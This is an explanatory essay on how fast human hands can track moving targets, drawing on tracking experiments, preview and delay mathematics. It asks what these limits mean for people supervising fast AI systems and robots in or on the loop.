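# Human tracking limits and the oversight of fast AI systems

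## What is pursuit tracking, and what has it to do with overseeing AI?

Pursuit tracking is the task of keeping a cursor on a moving target by hand while watching both. Pilots, gunners and drivers do versions of it. Since the middle of the twentieth century, engineers have studied a simple laboratory version, in which a dot moves around a screen and the subject tries to keep a circle around it. When the dot moves unpredictably, people track it accurately only if most of its movement stays below about one cycle (one full swing back and forth) per second, according to Elkind (1956), *Characteristics of Simple Manual Control Systems*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

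*Introducing Helix 02*, from the robotics company Figure, describes a humanoid robot whose control software sends new target positions to its joints 200 times a second, while a lower layer corrects balance and contact 1,000 times a second. A person needs roughly a fifth of a second to start responding when the dot jumps. In that time, the robot's joints receive about 40 new sets of targets, and the lower layer makes about 200 corrections.

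Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor what it does and can intervene or override it. A person whose hand cannot keep up with a dot that swings twice a second may also be unable to oversee a machine that corrects itself hundreds of times a second. Whether this follows depends on what tracking experiments measure and what oversight requires.

### The tracking loop

A control loop is a repeating cycle in which a system measures something, acts on it and measures again. A thermostat works this way, and so does a person tracking a dot. The eye sees the gap between the circle and the dot, the hand moves to close it, and the eye sees whatever gap remains.

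Elkind used two kinds of display. In the pursuit display, the dot moves with the target and the circle moves with the subject's hand. In the compensatory display, the dot stays at the centre and the circle shows only the error, the difference between target and response, which the subject tries to cancel. Subjects track better with the pursuit display, particularly when the target is fast. Elkind's explanation is that people who can see the target can predict where it is going and start early. The compensatory display doesn't show whether a growing error comes from the target or from the subject's own hand.

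Displays for supervising AI differ in roughly the same way. An alarm that shows only how far a system has strayed from normal resembles a compensatory display, while a screen that shows the system's behaviour beside its operator's intention is closer to a pursuit display. Results from one type of display do not automatically apply to the other. The most common mathematical description of a person steering a machine, the crossover model, is valid only for compensatory displays, as Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2019) point out in *Manual Control with Pursuit Displays*.

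The vocabulary for measuring tracking is easiest to learn from one sine wave. Let the target swing smoothly from side to side *f* times a second, so that its position at time *t* is

r(t) = A sin(360° × f × t).

A person following it produces a swing of the same frequency, but of a different size and somewhat late:

y(t) = g × A sin(360° × f × t − φ).

Here *g* is the gain, the size of the response divided by the size of the target's movement, and φ is the phase lag, which is how late the response is, expressed as an angle of the cycle. Carducci and Brown (2024), in *Tool Compensation and User Strategy during Human-Robot Teleoperation*, measured both in people who turned a grip with the wrist to keep a pointer on a ball moving round the edge of a disk. Perfect tracking has a gain of 1 and a phase lag of 0. The pointer turns too far when the gain is above 1 and not far enough when it is below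 1.

A fixed delay of τ seconds turns into a phase lag by simple arithmetic:

φ = 360° × f × τ.

With a delay of 0.2 seconds and a target moving at 1 cycle per second, the cursor lags by 72 degrees, a fifth of the cycle. With the same delay, the lag is only 36 degrees at half a cycle per second, but 144 degrees at 2 cycles per second, which puts the cursor on the wrong side of the screen most of the time. The lag grows because a faster target moves through more of its cycle before the person responds.

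The delay in this formula is an effective delay, the single figure that best represents all the lags between seeing and moving. Elkind puts it at 0.10 to 0.40 seconds in simple tracking tasks. The retina, the nerves and muscle contraction together account for only 0.05 to 0.10 seconds of that. Most of the rest is central processing, which takes longer as the task becomes more complex, so a figure from a dot-following task probably underestimates the delay for someone who has to work out what a dot means.

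Machines also have effective delays, which are easily confused with the rate at which their control loops repeat. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* gives the end-to-end delay of Ace, a robot that plays table tennis against professionals, as 20.2 milliseconds, compared with roughly 230 for elite human players. Sony AI reports elsewhere that the robot's controller runs at 1,000 cycles a second. Ace therefore issues a command every millisecond but takes about 20 milliseconds to respond to what it sees. Treated as a pure delay, 20.2 milliseconds produces a lag of 72 degrees only when the target reaches about 10 cycles per second, ten times the frequency at which a 0.2-second delay produces the same lag.

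Gain and phase lag combine into one score, the relative error. This is the mean-square tracking error (the average of the squared gap between target and cursor) divided by the mean-square error of not responding at all. For a single sine wave it works out as

relative error = 1 + g² − 2g cos φ.

A person who keeps the hand still has a gain of 0 and scores exactly 1. Someone who copies the size of the movement perfectly but 0.2 seconds late scores 0.38 at half a cycle per second, which is better than doing nothing. At 1 cycle per second the same delay gives a score of 1.38, so the cursor would have stayed closer to the target, on this measure, if the person had let go of the stick. Elkind's general formula for relative error has the same three terms, summed over all the frequencies in the target.

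Bandwidth is the range of frequencies over which a response still follows its target usefully, so a figure for human bandwidth means little without the criterion for "usefully". Engineers often take the frequency at which the gain has dropped to about 0.71. By that standard the late copyist has unlimited bandwidth, because the gain never drops. If the relative error must stay below 1, the same person's bandwidth ends before 1 cycle per second.

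People learn the rhythm of a sine wave and anticipate it, so the 72-degree example describes only someone who reacts without predicting. Elkind notes that people's response to a slow sine wave is nearly in phase with the target. *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control* found that people followed sine waves with a lag shorter than the lowest estimates of the delay in human feedback, whereas their lag behind irregular targets was about what visual feedback would produce. To prevent prediction, Elkind usually built targets by adding 40 to 144 sine waves of different frequencies, enough that no repetition was obvious, and then measured the response at each frequency.

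### In the loop and on the loop

People who write about AI also speak of loops, but mostly mean something looser than a control loop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to separate traditions in aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. In aviation, the human's job is to prevent unintended harm. In the weapons debate, it is to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning, it is to supply feedback for further training. Someone supervising an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with some autonomy, may now have all three jobs at once.

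In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) draw a cleaner distinction, based on what happens if the person does nothing. A person is in the loop when the system's action cannot take effect until that person acts or approves, a position Baum and Laux compare to a gate. A person is on the loop when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene, which makes the position a switch. They place the dividing line between two neighbouring steps of an older scale of automation. On the lower step, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. On the next, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. The screens for the two steps could look almost identical, but if the human doesn't respond, the action goes ahead only on the higher step.

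A slow human overseer causes different problems in the loop and on the loop. In the loop, the agent must wait for a person to approve each payment, so a slow approver makes the payments late. On the loop, the agent pays first while a person watches, so a slow watcher lets wrong payments through.

Requiring approval only partly solves the problem, though. If an agent submits 600 payments an hour, the reviewer has six seconds for each, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that this kind of control degrades into rubber-stamping as the volume grows. Baum and Laux do not count someone who clicks "approve" without judgment as an overseer.

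A person can have several roles in overseeing the same machine. Baum and Laux describe a car that changes lanes only when its driver confirms, which puts the driver in the loop. The car chooses its route unless the driver overrides it, which puts the driver on the loop. It also brakes by itself in an emergency, when nobody can intervene in time. A person can still adjust in advance how readily the brakes trigger, and Baum and Laux also count this as corrective control, which they call anticipatory.

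### Wiener's warning

The worry about speed is older than any of these terms. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician whose book *Cybernetics* dealt with control and communication in living organisms and machines, raised it in a 1960 article in *Science*. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the common assumption that a machine built by humans must always remain open to human interference. He granted that people may be able, in principle, to understand any machine they make, but they may understand it only long after it has finished its task, when criticism is useless. Because human action is slow, he wrote, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". He gave the example of a car that has already hit the wall by the time the driver has seen the danger and reacted.

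Wiener had in mind machines that learn. After 10 to 20 hours of play, checkers programs of this kind could already beat their programmers, using tactics the programmers had not foreseen. He concluded that while such a machine is still running, and someone might still prevent the damage, its designer no longer understands how it reaches its decisions.

He also saw that the power to stop a machine is not enough. Human action is a feedback process, and it fails without information. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but the patient cannot stand because the brain no longer receives signals about the body's position. Likewise, people in charge of a machine that handles data faster than they can may be able to switch it off but not know when they should until it is too late.

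Wiener's argument, however, concerns a mismatch between time scales, not a tracking limit. Another of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Faster reflexes would not have saved the owner. Wiener says that such trouble arises when two partners work on different time scales, whichever is faster. Where people cannot interfere once the machine has started, he advises them to be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. People with slow reactions can still do this, because it requires judgment before the machine runs.

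### A test of oversight, and the argument from tracking

Wiener's examples suggest that oversight is meaningful when, before the harm becomes irreversible, a person has time to act, enough information to judge, and the power to change the outcome.

Recent work on AI oversight sets out much the same requirements. Baum and Laux say an overseer needs capacity, information and authority as well as the right causal position. Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish whether the overseer is able to act, which covers permission, skill, willingness and a correct picture of the situation, from whether any available intervention would deal with the risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds, on authority, that people must be able to override a system without damaging their careers.

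Time usually gets less prominence. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) names time pressure as one contextual factor, beside the design of the workplace and the clarity of roles. For fast systems it deserves a condition of its own, since authority and skill are worth nothing to a person whose stop command arrives after the damage. The condition compares two durations:

oversight time < time to irreversible harm.

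Oversight time is the time from the start of a fault until a human intervention takes effect. Time to irreversible harm is the time from the start of the fault until it causes damage that nobody can undo. Neither is the same as the speed of the system. If a program sends a thousand wrong payments in a second and the bank can recall them until midnight, the overseer has until midnight. If the program deletes the only copy of a file, the time available may be a few milliseconds, even if the program does nothing else all day.

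With the test in place, the argument from tracking can take an explicit form:

1. Above some frequency, a human hand cannot follow the changes of an unpredictable target.
2. To oversee a system, a person must follow its changes.
3. Therefore, nobody can oversee a system whose changes come faster than that frequency.

Experiments can test the claim about the hand, and some limit of this kind certainly exists. The claim about oversight is much less certain, and it depends on what "follow" means. In a tracking experiment, following a target means reproducing its movement continuously, at the same frequency and with little lag. If the word keeps that meaning throughout, the argument is valid, but it is hard to see why an overseer should have to reproduce what the system does. The cursor in a tracking experiment moves only when the subject's hand moves it, so by Baum and Laux's definition the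 subject is in the loop, working as part of the process rather than overseeing it. Someone who watches a robot and can cut its power has a different job, which may require only one movement in an hour.

If "follow" means something weaker, such as noticing and understanding the changes that matter, the claim about oversight becomes far more plausible. But the experiments on hand movements then no longer support the conclusion, because they did not measure noticing or understanding. In an influential philosophical account cited by Baum and Laux, control depends on how a system responds to human reasons, which is also different from matching the system's movements.

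The argument could therefore underestimate or overestimate what people can oversee. It would rule out oversight of a robot that adjusts its balance 1,000 times a second, even if a person has ample time to stop it before it reaches anything fragile. It also gives no reason to worry about a system that changes once a minute, slowly enough for anyone to track by hand, even if the person in charge needs an hour to see that the changes are wrong.

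## How fast can a human hand follow a moving target?

Tracking experiments give several estimates of the frequency above which a hand cannot follow an unpredictable target. Most fall between 0.5 and 2 cycles per second, or hertz (Hz). The estimate depends on how regular the target's motion is, what the display shows and how the machine responds to the hand.

### Unpredictable targets

Elkind's experiments come closest to testing the claim as it stands. His three subjects, all MIT staff, slid a light stylus that felt like a pencil over the screen of one oscilloscope while the dot and the circle moved from side to side on another. The stylus had almost no friction, and the circle moved exactly as far as the stylus did. Elkind wanted the task to be as simple and natural as possible, so that his results would set an upper bound on what people can do with more awkward equipment. Before the measured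 runs, the subjects practised for about a week, in some thirty runs of four minutes each.

In the main series, each target's motion combined evenly spaced frequencies of equal strength up to a sharp cutoff. Elkind tried eight cutoffs between 0.16 and 4 Hz and kept the dot's typical (root-mean-square) distance from the centre at one inch. Each run lasted five minutes, and he scored the last four. The table gives the relative error, which is 0 for perfect tracking and 1 for a motionless hand. Its last column gives the typical distance between circle and dot, calculated from the pursuit scores.

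| Highest frequency in the target (Hz) | Relative error, pursuit display | Relative error, compensatory display | Typical miss, pursuit display (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.11 |
| 0.24 | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.024 | 0.063 | 0.16 |
| 0.64 | 0.067 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 1.6 | 0.90 | 1.29 | 0.95 |
| 2.4 | 1.65 | 1.47 | 1.28 |
| 4.0 | 1.65 | not attempted | 1.28 |

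Up to 0.64 Hz, people using the pursuit display, which shows the target, stayed within about a quarter of an inch of a dot that typically strayed an inch from the centre. Between 0.64 and 0.96 Hz, the relative error more than tripled on this display and rose fivefold on the compensatory display, which shows only the error. At 1.6 Hz, subjects did barely better than a motionless hand on the pursuit display and worse than one on the compensatory display. At 2.4 Hz, they did worse than a motionless hand on both. None of the three subjects was willing to try the 4 Hz target on the compensatory display.

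Each frequency in the table is the highest in the target's movement. A target with a cutoff of 0.96 Hz has half its power (its mean-square movement) below 0.48 Hz, so a score of 0.24 describes how well people follow a mixture of frequencies up to 0.96 Hz, not a steady swing at 0.96 Hz.

The share of the hand's movement that is related to the target also falls as the target speeds up. For cutoffs up to 0.64 Hz, Elkind could account for at least 97 per cent of the power in the hand's movement as a proportional response to the target. The share was about 90 per cent at 0.96 Hz and less than half at 2.4 and 4 Hz. At those two highest cutoffs, the subjects still moved the stylus energetically, but most of that movement had no consistent relation to the target.

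Fast movement in a target also spoils the tracking of its slow movement. Elkind made one target by passing a random signal through a simple filter, which cut the power by half at 0.24 Hz and by more at higher frequencies, leaving some movement up to 2.88 Hz. The target looked like a slow drift with a jitter on top. By the formula for such a filter, only about a ninth of the power lay above 0.96 Hz, so a person who tracked all the slower movement perfectly and ignored the rest would have had a relative error of about 0.11. The measured error with the pursuit display was 0.61, compared with 0.01 for a target with a sharp cutoff at 0.24 Hz.

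In other runs, Elkind weakened only the fast part of a target. He had to cut it to about a hundredth of its power before people followed the slow part as well as they did when the slow part was alone. The limit is therefore not a clean threshold, because faster movement on the same display may keep a person from following a slow change.

People might track better if they ignored movement too fast to follow. Two subjects tried this with the pursuit display, aiming to follow only the slow movements of the two fastest targets. Their error fell from 1.65 to 1.34 with the 2.4 Hz target and from 1.65 to 1.24 with the 4 Hz target, but both results were still worse than doing nothing. Trying the same approach on the drifting target with jitter changed the score only from 0.61 to 0.60. Elkind concluded that his subjects were not very good at filtering out fast movement, even when they tried to.

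The sample was small, with only three people, all of whom knew what the experiment was about. Their results were very similar, though, with gain varying by only about 3 per cent around its average in compensatory runs at 0.64 Hz. Elkind expected people to differ more on harder targets, so the figures above 1 Hz deserve less confidence than those below it.

A more recent experiment seems at first to put the limit higher. In *De novo learning versus adaptation of continuous control*, Yang, Cowan and Haith (2021) had 20 people follow a target that moved in two dimensions on a screen. Its motion along each axis was the sum of seven sine waves, with frequencies from 0.1 to 2.15 Hz. The participants' forearms rested on a sled that floated on air, which kept friction low. With the display working normally, a proportional response to the target accounted for about 75 per cent of their hand movement,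 even though the target's motion included frequencies above 2 Hz.

Differences in the target and the measure explain much of the contrast with Elkind. Yang and colleagues made their faster sine waves smaller. By the amplitudes they list, roughly three quarters of the target's power lay at 0.65 Hz or below, compared with about a quarter in Elkind's 2.4 Hz target. Their 75 per cent is a coherence, which measures how consistently the hand responds at each frequency and is unaffected by a constant delay. A hand that copied the target perfectly but half a second late would have a coherence of 1 and a large tracking error. The experiment shows that people keep responding to small, fast components of an unpredictable target, but not that they follow them accurately.

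### Regular targets

A single sine wave is the opposite extreme, since it is completely predictable after a few swings. Carducci and Brown had 30 adults, mostly in their twenties, track a ball with a pointer as it swung up to 45 degrees either side of the top of its disk. Participants turned the grip by rotating the forearm, as if turning a key. Each trial ran for 20 seconds at full swing. The test frequencies were 0.55, 1.15, 1.55, 1.85, 2.05 and 2.35 Hz, and training used 1.25 Hz.

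Above 1.25 Hz, Carducci and Brown reduced the ball's swing as its frequency rose, so that its top speed stayed the same. Otherwise people would have had to make large movements at very high speed. This keeps speed from dominating the results, but it also makes the fast targets easier to follow than full-sized ones would have been.

As the target's frequency rose, the size of the hand's movements (gain) became less accurate before their timing (phase lag) did. The gain at 0.55 Hz differed from the gain at every faster frequency. It changed only modestly between 1.15 and 1.55 Hz, then worsened significantly at each further step. The phase lag at 1.15, 1.25 and 1.55 Hz did not differ significantly from the lag at 0.55 Hz. It was first clearly worse at 1.85 Hz, and worse again at 2.35 Hz. Carducci and Brown place the change at about 1.75 Hz. They plot the gains and lags but tabulate only the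 results of the significance tests, so the tables show where the changes occurred but not how large they were.

People can keep time with a regularly swinging target up to somewhere between 1.55 and 1.85 Hz, although the size of their movements becomes less accurate well before that. When the target moved randomly, with frequencies up to 1.6 Hz, Elkind's subjects scored close to what they would have scored by keeping their hands still. The two experiments used different movements and measures, so the difference between their results cannot be measured exactly. But people followed the regular target better, which agrees with other experiments on prediction.

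### What prediction adds

People can anticipate a target in two ways, which the psychologist E. C. Poulton distinguished in the 1950s. In speed anticipation, they see how fast the target is moving and aim for where it will be in a moment. In course anticipation, they use a pattern they have learned, such as the rhythm of a sine wave. People can still use speed anticipation, but not course anticipation, when the target's movement never repeats.

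In *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control*, 28 people trailed a predictable sine wave by 54 milliseconds on average and an irregular target by 221 milliseconds. Both targets moved very slowly, below 0.1 Hz, so even the longer lag was only a few degrees of the cycle, and the overall error did not differ significantly between them. If the lags stayed the same at 1 Hz, however, a person who copied the size of the movement exactly would have a relative error of 0.11 with the shorter lag and 1.64 with the longer one.

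Elkind also used targets that were partly regular and partly random. He confined a random signal to a narrow band of frequencies, so the dot swung at a nearly steady rhythm while the size of the swing drifted unpredictably. He tried three bands, the highest from 1.44 to 1.92 Hz. With the pursuit display, the lag in the middle of each band was nearly zero, which agrees well with the timing that Carducci and Brown found for pure sine waves. The gain, however, was no better than with a broad random target that reached the same top frequency. People can use a steady rhythm to time their movements, but it doesn't help them judge how far to move when the size of the swing keeps changing.

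Even with fully random targets, people seem to predict a little. If a target has equal power at all frequencies up to a cutoff *f*, a person who copies it perfectly but τ seconds late scores

relative error = 2 − 2 × sin(x) / x, where x = 2π × f × τ, in radians.

With a delay of 0.2 seconds, this gives scores of 0.08 at 0.40 Hz, 0.21 at 0.64 Hz and 0.45 at 0.96 Hz. Elkind's subjects did much better with the pursuit display, scoring 0.024, 0.067 and 0.24. A quicker reaction could also produce these scores, but speed anticipation better explains why the same people, using the same stylus, lagged considerably more on the compensatory display, where they could not see the target's own motion. The advantage shrinks as the target gets faster, and at 1.6 Hz the subjects scored 0.90, against a calculated 1.10. Elkind suggested that the dot may by then move too fast for anyone to judge its speed well.

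It is unclear how much of this anticipation is deliberate, and much of it may depend on the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. In *Contribution of the Cerebellum to Predictive Motor Control*, Kakei, Lee and colleagues (2019) had 13 healthy adults follow a target with the wrist along a path they had practised three times. Below 0.5 Hz, their muscle activity reflected both the position and the velocity of the target, as expected if they were moving with the target rather than after it. Between 0.5 and 3 Hz, they corrected position errors with small stepwise movements. In 19 patients with cerebellar disease, the velocity-related part of the muscle activity was weaker, and patients with less of this activity tracked less accurately.

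The target in Kakei and colleagues' experiment contained hardly any movement above 0.5 Hz, so any faster wrist movement had to come from the person. The 0.5 Hz figure therefore separates following from correcting in this particular task, but does not establish the frequency at which human prediction fails.

### Why the muscles are not the main limit

A person who cannot follow a random target at 1.6 Hz can keep time with a nearly regular one at the same frequency. The same muscles must move about as fast in both cases, so they cannot be the reason the random target is so much harder.

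Elkind reports that the eyes and the muscles can each respond at up to about 10 Hz, but people guiding a movement by sight can make no more than two or three controlled movements a second. People can easily drum their fingers on a table faster than that, because drumming requires no target. Most of the gap between 10 Hz and the rate of sight-guided movement comes from the delay between seeing and moving, because the target has already moved by the time the hand corrects its position.

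Elkind also varied the size of the movement. His subjects tracked a random target with a cutoff of 0.64 Hz at three amplitudes, the largest ten times the smallest. They could choose how to move, and used their fingers for the smallest movements and the wrist or forearm for the largest. With the compensatory display, their tracking was much the same at all three sizes. Elkind concluded that the different muscle groups can move about equally fast and with about the same relative precision, even though a forearm weighs far more than a finger. He did not assign each subject one joint and compare the joints, and he did not repeat the test with faster targets, so his conclusion is best supported at moderate speeds.

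With the pursuit display, the smallest movements did make tracking worse. Since the hand movements were essentially the same on both displays, Elkind looked for a visual cause. When the dot moves only about a tenth of an inch, people have trouble seeing how fast it is going and predict its motion less well. The scale of the display can therefore limit tracking before hand speed does.

### Preview

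In many real tasks, people see more than the target's present position, as drivers do when they see the road ahead. Experimenters imitate this by drawing the next stretch of the target's path on the screen, which they call preview. In *Effects of Preview on Human Control Behavior in Tracking Tasks*, van der El, Pool and colleagues (2018) studied how people use preview by giving 12 participants either none or one second of it. The participants used three kinds of control. The stick set the marker's position in the simplest kind, and its speed or acceleration in the other two.

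To track a path as well as they can, people need half a second of preview when the stick sets position and a full second when it sets acceleration, because the machine then responds more slowly to the hand. In a model fitted to one participant, the person responded to a point on the path 0.55 seconds ahead under position control, 0.70 seconds ahead under speed control and 0.99 seconds ahead under acceleration control.

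Preview mainly reduces the lag. In an older experiment with two subjects, which van der El and colleagues reproduce, one second of preview brought the response much closer to being in phase with the target but did not clearly improve the gain. In their own simulations, the marker followed the target far more closely with preview but cut inside its sharpest bends. Following the target's fastest movements too took much more work with the stick and improved accuracy only slightly.

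*Effects of Target Trajectory Bandwidth on Manual Control Behavior* (van der El, Pool and colleagues, 2020), a later paper from the same group, shows that preview also changes the frequency at which tracking fails. Participants tracked targets with cutoffs of about 0.24, 0.40 and 0.64 Hz, using acceleration control throughout. Steering this way is hard because the stick sets the marker's acceleration, so the person has to push back to slow the marker down.

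The group first simulated a typical person using a compensatory display. The simulated errors were larger than the target's own movement at frequencies between about 0.24 and 0.95 Hz. When the simulated person could respond to the path about one second ahead, and smoothed it a little, errors stayed smaller than the target's movement at all frequencies below about 0.95 Hz. The experiment with people was consistent with the simulations. As the target became faster, participants without preview responded to it less strongly, while those with preview had little need to change their behavior.

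These results suggest that people can track worse or better than Elkind's figures indicate, depending on the machine and the preview. His cursor moved exactly with the hand, which few machines do. With a sluggish machine and no preview, tracking can start to suffer at a quarter of a cycle per second, but a second of preview can restore most of the lost performance. A robot that displays its planned path for the next second gives the person watching it this kind of preview, provided it follows that path.

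### Practice and force feedback

Practice helps most when the target's motion has a pattern to learn. *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control* cites earlier work in which people followed repeated stretches of a random-looking target's path more accurately than new ones, even when they had not noticed the repetition. With a target that never repeats, the gains seem to stop early. After their week of training, Elkind's subjects tracked random targets in a first set of runs and again an hour, four hours and four days later, and their performance showed no clear trend. Nobody in these experiments practised for months, so the results do not show how well a professional might track.

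For regular targets, Carducci and Brown found that participants matched the size of the swings better on their fourth attempt than on their first, but their timing did not improve significantly. This may be because people pick up the rhythm within the first few swings and then have only the size left to adjust.

Practice can also mean learning an unfamiliar control, and Yang and colleagues found the clearest limit there. After measuring normal tracking, they mirrored the display along a diagonal for ten of their participants, so that moving the hand right moved the cursor up. In a single session, these participants made 450 practice reaches to fixed points between their first and last tests with the mirrored display. By the end they had learned to move in the new direction at frequencies up to 0.65 Hz, but at 1.15 Hz and above their hands still responded much as if the display were normal.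 Yang and colleagues put the limit for coping with the reversal at around 1 Hz.

The learned response was also slower. The mirror group lagged 191 milliseconds further behind the target than before the reversal, averaged over all frequencies. Most participants said that their tracking got worse when they thought about how to move their hands. A person using an unfamiliar control may therefore track a slow target well but fall back on old habits when the target speeds up, which is when those habits do the most harm.

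Force feedback, in which motors push back on the hand to convey what the machine is touching, made little difference. Carducci and Brown connected the grip to the pointer with a steel rod, with a pair of motors that passed on the hand's movement but no force, and with the same motors also returning force to the hand. The pointer's accuracy did not differ significantly between the three. The two motorised versions performed almost identically, so adding force had no measurable effect. The difference between the rod and each motorised version was close to significant, so a direct mechanical link may have a small advantage.

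Participants compensated for the difference between the rod and the motors by turning the grip by different amounts, so the pointer moved similarly with both. They became less able to do this as the target sped up. Afterwards, they tended to disagree that they had relied on what they felt through the grip, and reported relying more on their eyes. Carducci and Brown note that force feedback often helps people who operate machines at a distance, but participants in this task were following a visible target and could learn little from touch about where it would go next.

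### A range for each kind of target

The measured limit depends on how much error is allowed. For Elkind's random targets, the table below uses a strict standard and a lenient one. The strict standard is a relative error of 0.1, which means a typical miss of about a third of the target's typical movement. The lenient standard is a relative error of 1, which a person could match by keeping the hand still. Elkind did not test the exact frequencies at which his subjects reached these error levels, so the figures come from straight lines drawn between neighbouring measurements. The other rows use the standards of their own experiments.

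| Target and control | Follows up to about | Fails from about | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, target visible (Elkind) | 0.7 Hz | 1.7 Hz | relative error of 0.1, then 1 |
| Random, only the error visible (Elkind) | 0.5 Hz | 1.3 Hz | relative error of 0.1, then 1 |
| Random, newly learned mirror-reversed control (Yang and colleagues) | 0.65 Hz | 1.15 Hz | hand moves in the newly learned direction |
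| Single sine wave (Carducci and Brown) | 1.55 Hz | 1.85 Hz | timing no worse than at 0.55 Hz |
| Acceleration control, only the error visible, simulated (van der El and colleagues) | 0.24 Hz | 0.24 Hz | error smaller than the target's movement |
| Acceleration control, about 1 second of preview, simulated (van der El and colleagues) | 0.95 Hz | 0.95 Hz | error smaller than the target's movement |

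Each frequency listed for a random target is the highest of several in its motion, whereas a sine wave has only one. The sine-wave row also measures only timing, and people start to get the size of the swing wrong at lower frequencies. Watching a machine for unforeseen faults is more like tracking a random target, because such faults have no rhythm to learn. If the person watching also had to correct the machine continuously by hand, the useful range would end at roughly half to three quarters of a cycle per second, and it could end at a quarter of a cycle per second if the machine responded slowly.

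## Why does tracking fail, and when does correcting make things worse?

Tracking fails mainly because people act on old information. While a person's nerves and muscles carry out a correction, the target keeps moving, and if it moves fast enough, the correction adds to the error. Once the person's delay is known, fairly simple mathematics predicts how fast a target they can usefully follow, how strongly they can correct before the corrections cause swings that keep growing, and how quickly an error can grow and still be contained by someone with that delay.

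### Where the delay comes from

A correction begins in the retina, which takes about 50 to 70 milliseconds to turn a change of light into a nerve signal. Once the brain issues a command, it takes about 40 milliseconds to reach the arm, and the muscles need about 30 more to build up force. Together these stages take 120 to 140 milliseconds, somewhat more than the 50 to 100 that Elkind allowed for them. Central processing takes up the rest of the delay.

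Miall (1996), in *Task-Dependent Changes in Visual Feedback Control*, estimated the whole delay from a rhythm in people's tracking. When people follow an irregular target, their hand movements peak at certain frequencies. When Miall delayed what his subjects saw of their own movements, the peaks shifted together towards lower frequencies, as they should if they come from the loop between eye and hand. From the peaks he estimated a loop delay of about 341 milliseconds with a slow target and 264 when the task ran twice as fast. If the eye, nerves and muscles took the same time in both tasks, central processing fell from a little over 200 milliseconds to roughly 135.

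Miall suggests that people tune their visual feedback to the task. This tuning was limited, because the delay fell by less than a quarter when the target's speed doubled, so the lag still grew by about 55 per cent as a share of the target's cycle. His sample was small, with three people who had normal sensation and one who had lost feeling in the limbs. All four showed the same pattern, which suggests that people rely mainly on vision for this kind of tracking and that feeling the arm adds little.

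How well a person tracks a target depends more on the machine they are controlling than on the target. In *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, McRuer and Krendel (1974) analysed recordings of a professional instructor pilot who used a stiff stick to keep an error at zero. They slid the trace of the stick along the trace of the error until the two matched. The traces matched at a delay of 0.14 seconds when the stick set the speed of the controlled marker, and at 0.43 seconds when it set the marker's acceleration. In the second case the pilot had to judge how fast the error was changing as well as how large it was, and McRuer and Krendel attribute the extra time to that judgment.

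The same pilot's effective delay dropped to 0.07 seconds with a mildly unstable machine, which is less than the combined delay of the eye and muscles. This is possible because effective delay is estimated by fitting a model to the pilot's behavior, and responding to where the error is heading lowers the estimate.

McRuer and Krendel also found that delays shorten as targets get faster, by about 0.08 seconds for each extra 0.16 Hz of target bandwidth, within the fairly slow range they covered. They attributed most of this reduction to tenser muscles, which respond more quickly. Miall's result is consistent with this, but his method cannot separate muscle delays from brain delays, so the central-processing figures above are reliable only if the assumption behind them holds.

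Researchers have long disagreed about whether people correct continuously or in bursts. In 1947 the psychologist Kenneth Craik pointed out that tracking errors have a rhythm, repeating about every half second. This would fit a person who looks, chooses a movement, carries it out and only then looks again. The stepwise wrist corrections that Kakei and colleagues reported also look like bursts, and McRuer and Krendel saw pulse-like stick movements when the stick controlled acceleration.

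A continuous loop can also produce a rhythm. If a correction arrives half a cycle late, it reinforces the swing it was supposed to cancel, and the same happens at one and a half cycles, two and a half, and so on. Miall's peaks formed such a series, with a basic frequency and its odd multiples. But a person who waited to see the result of each burst before starting the next would also slow down when the feedback was late, so his experiment doesn't show whether people correct continuously or in separate bursts.

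Whether people correct continuously or at intervals makes little difference to the limits on tracking. Someone who corrects every 0.3 seconds acts on information that is, on average, 0.15 seconds older than it would be with continuous correction. An effective delay measured from that person's tracking already includes this extra time.

### When a late response is worse than none

When a person follows a target that moves as a single sine wave, without predicting it, the relative error is 1 + g² − 2g cos φ, where *g* is the gain and φ the phase lag. Keeping the hand still (*g* = 0) gives a relative error of 1.

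Suppose the person copies the size of the swing exactly, so that *g* is 1. The relative error is then 2 − 2 cos φ, which passes 1 when cos φ falls below one half, at a lag of 60 degrees. A drawing makes this plausible. If two arrows of equal length, one for the target and one for the hand, start from the same point at an angle of 60 degrees, the gap between their tips is exactly as long as either arrow. At any wider angle the gap is longer, and the person would do better to stop. With a delay of *T* seconds the lag is 360° × *f* × *T*, so it reaches 60 degrees at a frequency of

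f = 1 / (6T).

A cautious person can do better by making smaller movements. For a given lag, the error is smallest when the gain equals cos φ, and the relative error is then 1 − cos² φ. At a lag of 60 degrees, the best response is half the size of the target's swing and removes a quarter of the mean-square error. At 75 degrees the best response is only about a quarter of the target's size, and it removes less than 7 per cent. At 90 degrees the best gain is zero, so the person cannot reduce the error at all by following. That happens at

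f = 1 / (4T).

When the lag is slightly more than 90 degrees, a person could reduce the error by moving opposite to what they have just seen, because by then the target is more often on the other side. But this works only if the person can predict that the target will keep swinging at the same rate.

The table gives both thresholds for three plausible delays. The last column applies when the target moves randomly, with equal power at all frequencies up to a cutoff, and the response is a full-sized but late copy of it. By the formula given earlier, the relative error of this copy reaches 1 at a cutoff of about 0.30/*T*.

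| Delay (s) | Sine wave: full-sized response does harm above (Hz) | Sine wave: no response helps above (Hz) | Random target: full-sized response does harm above a cutoff of (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.11 | 1.67 | 2.0 |
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
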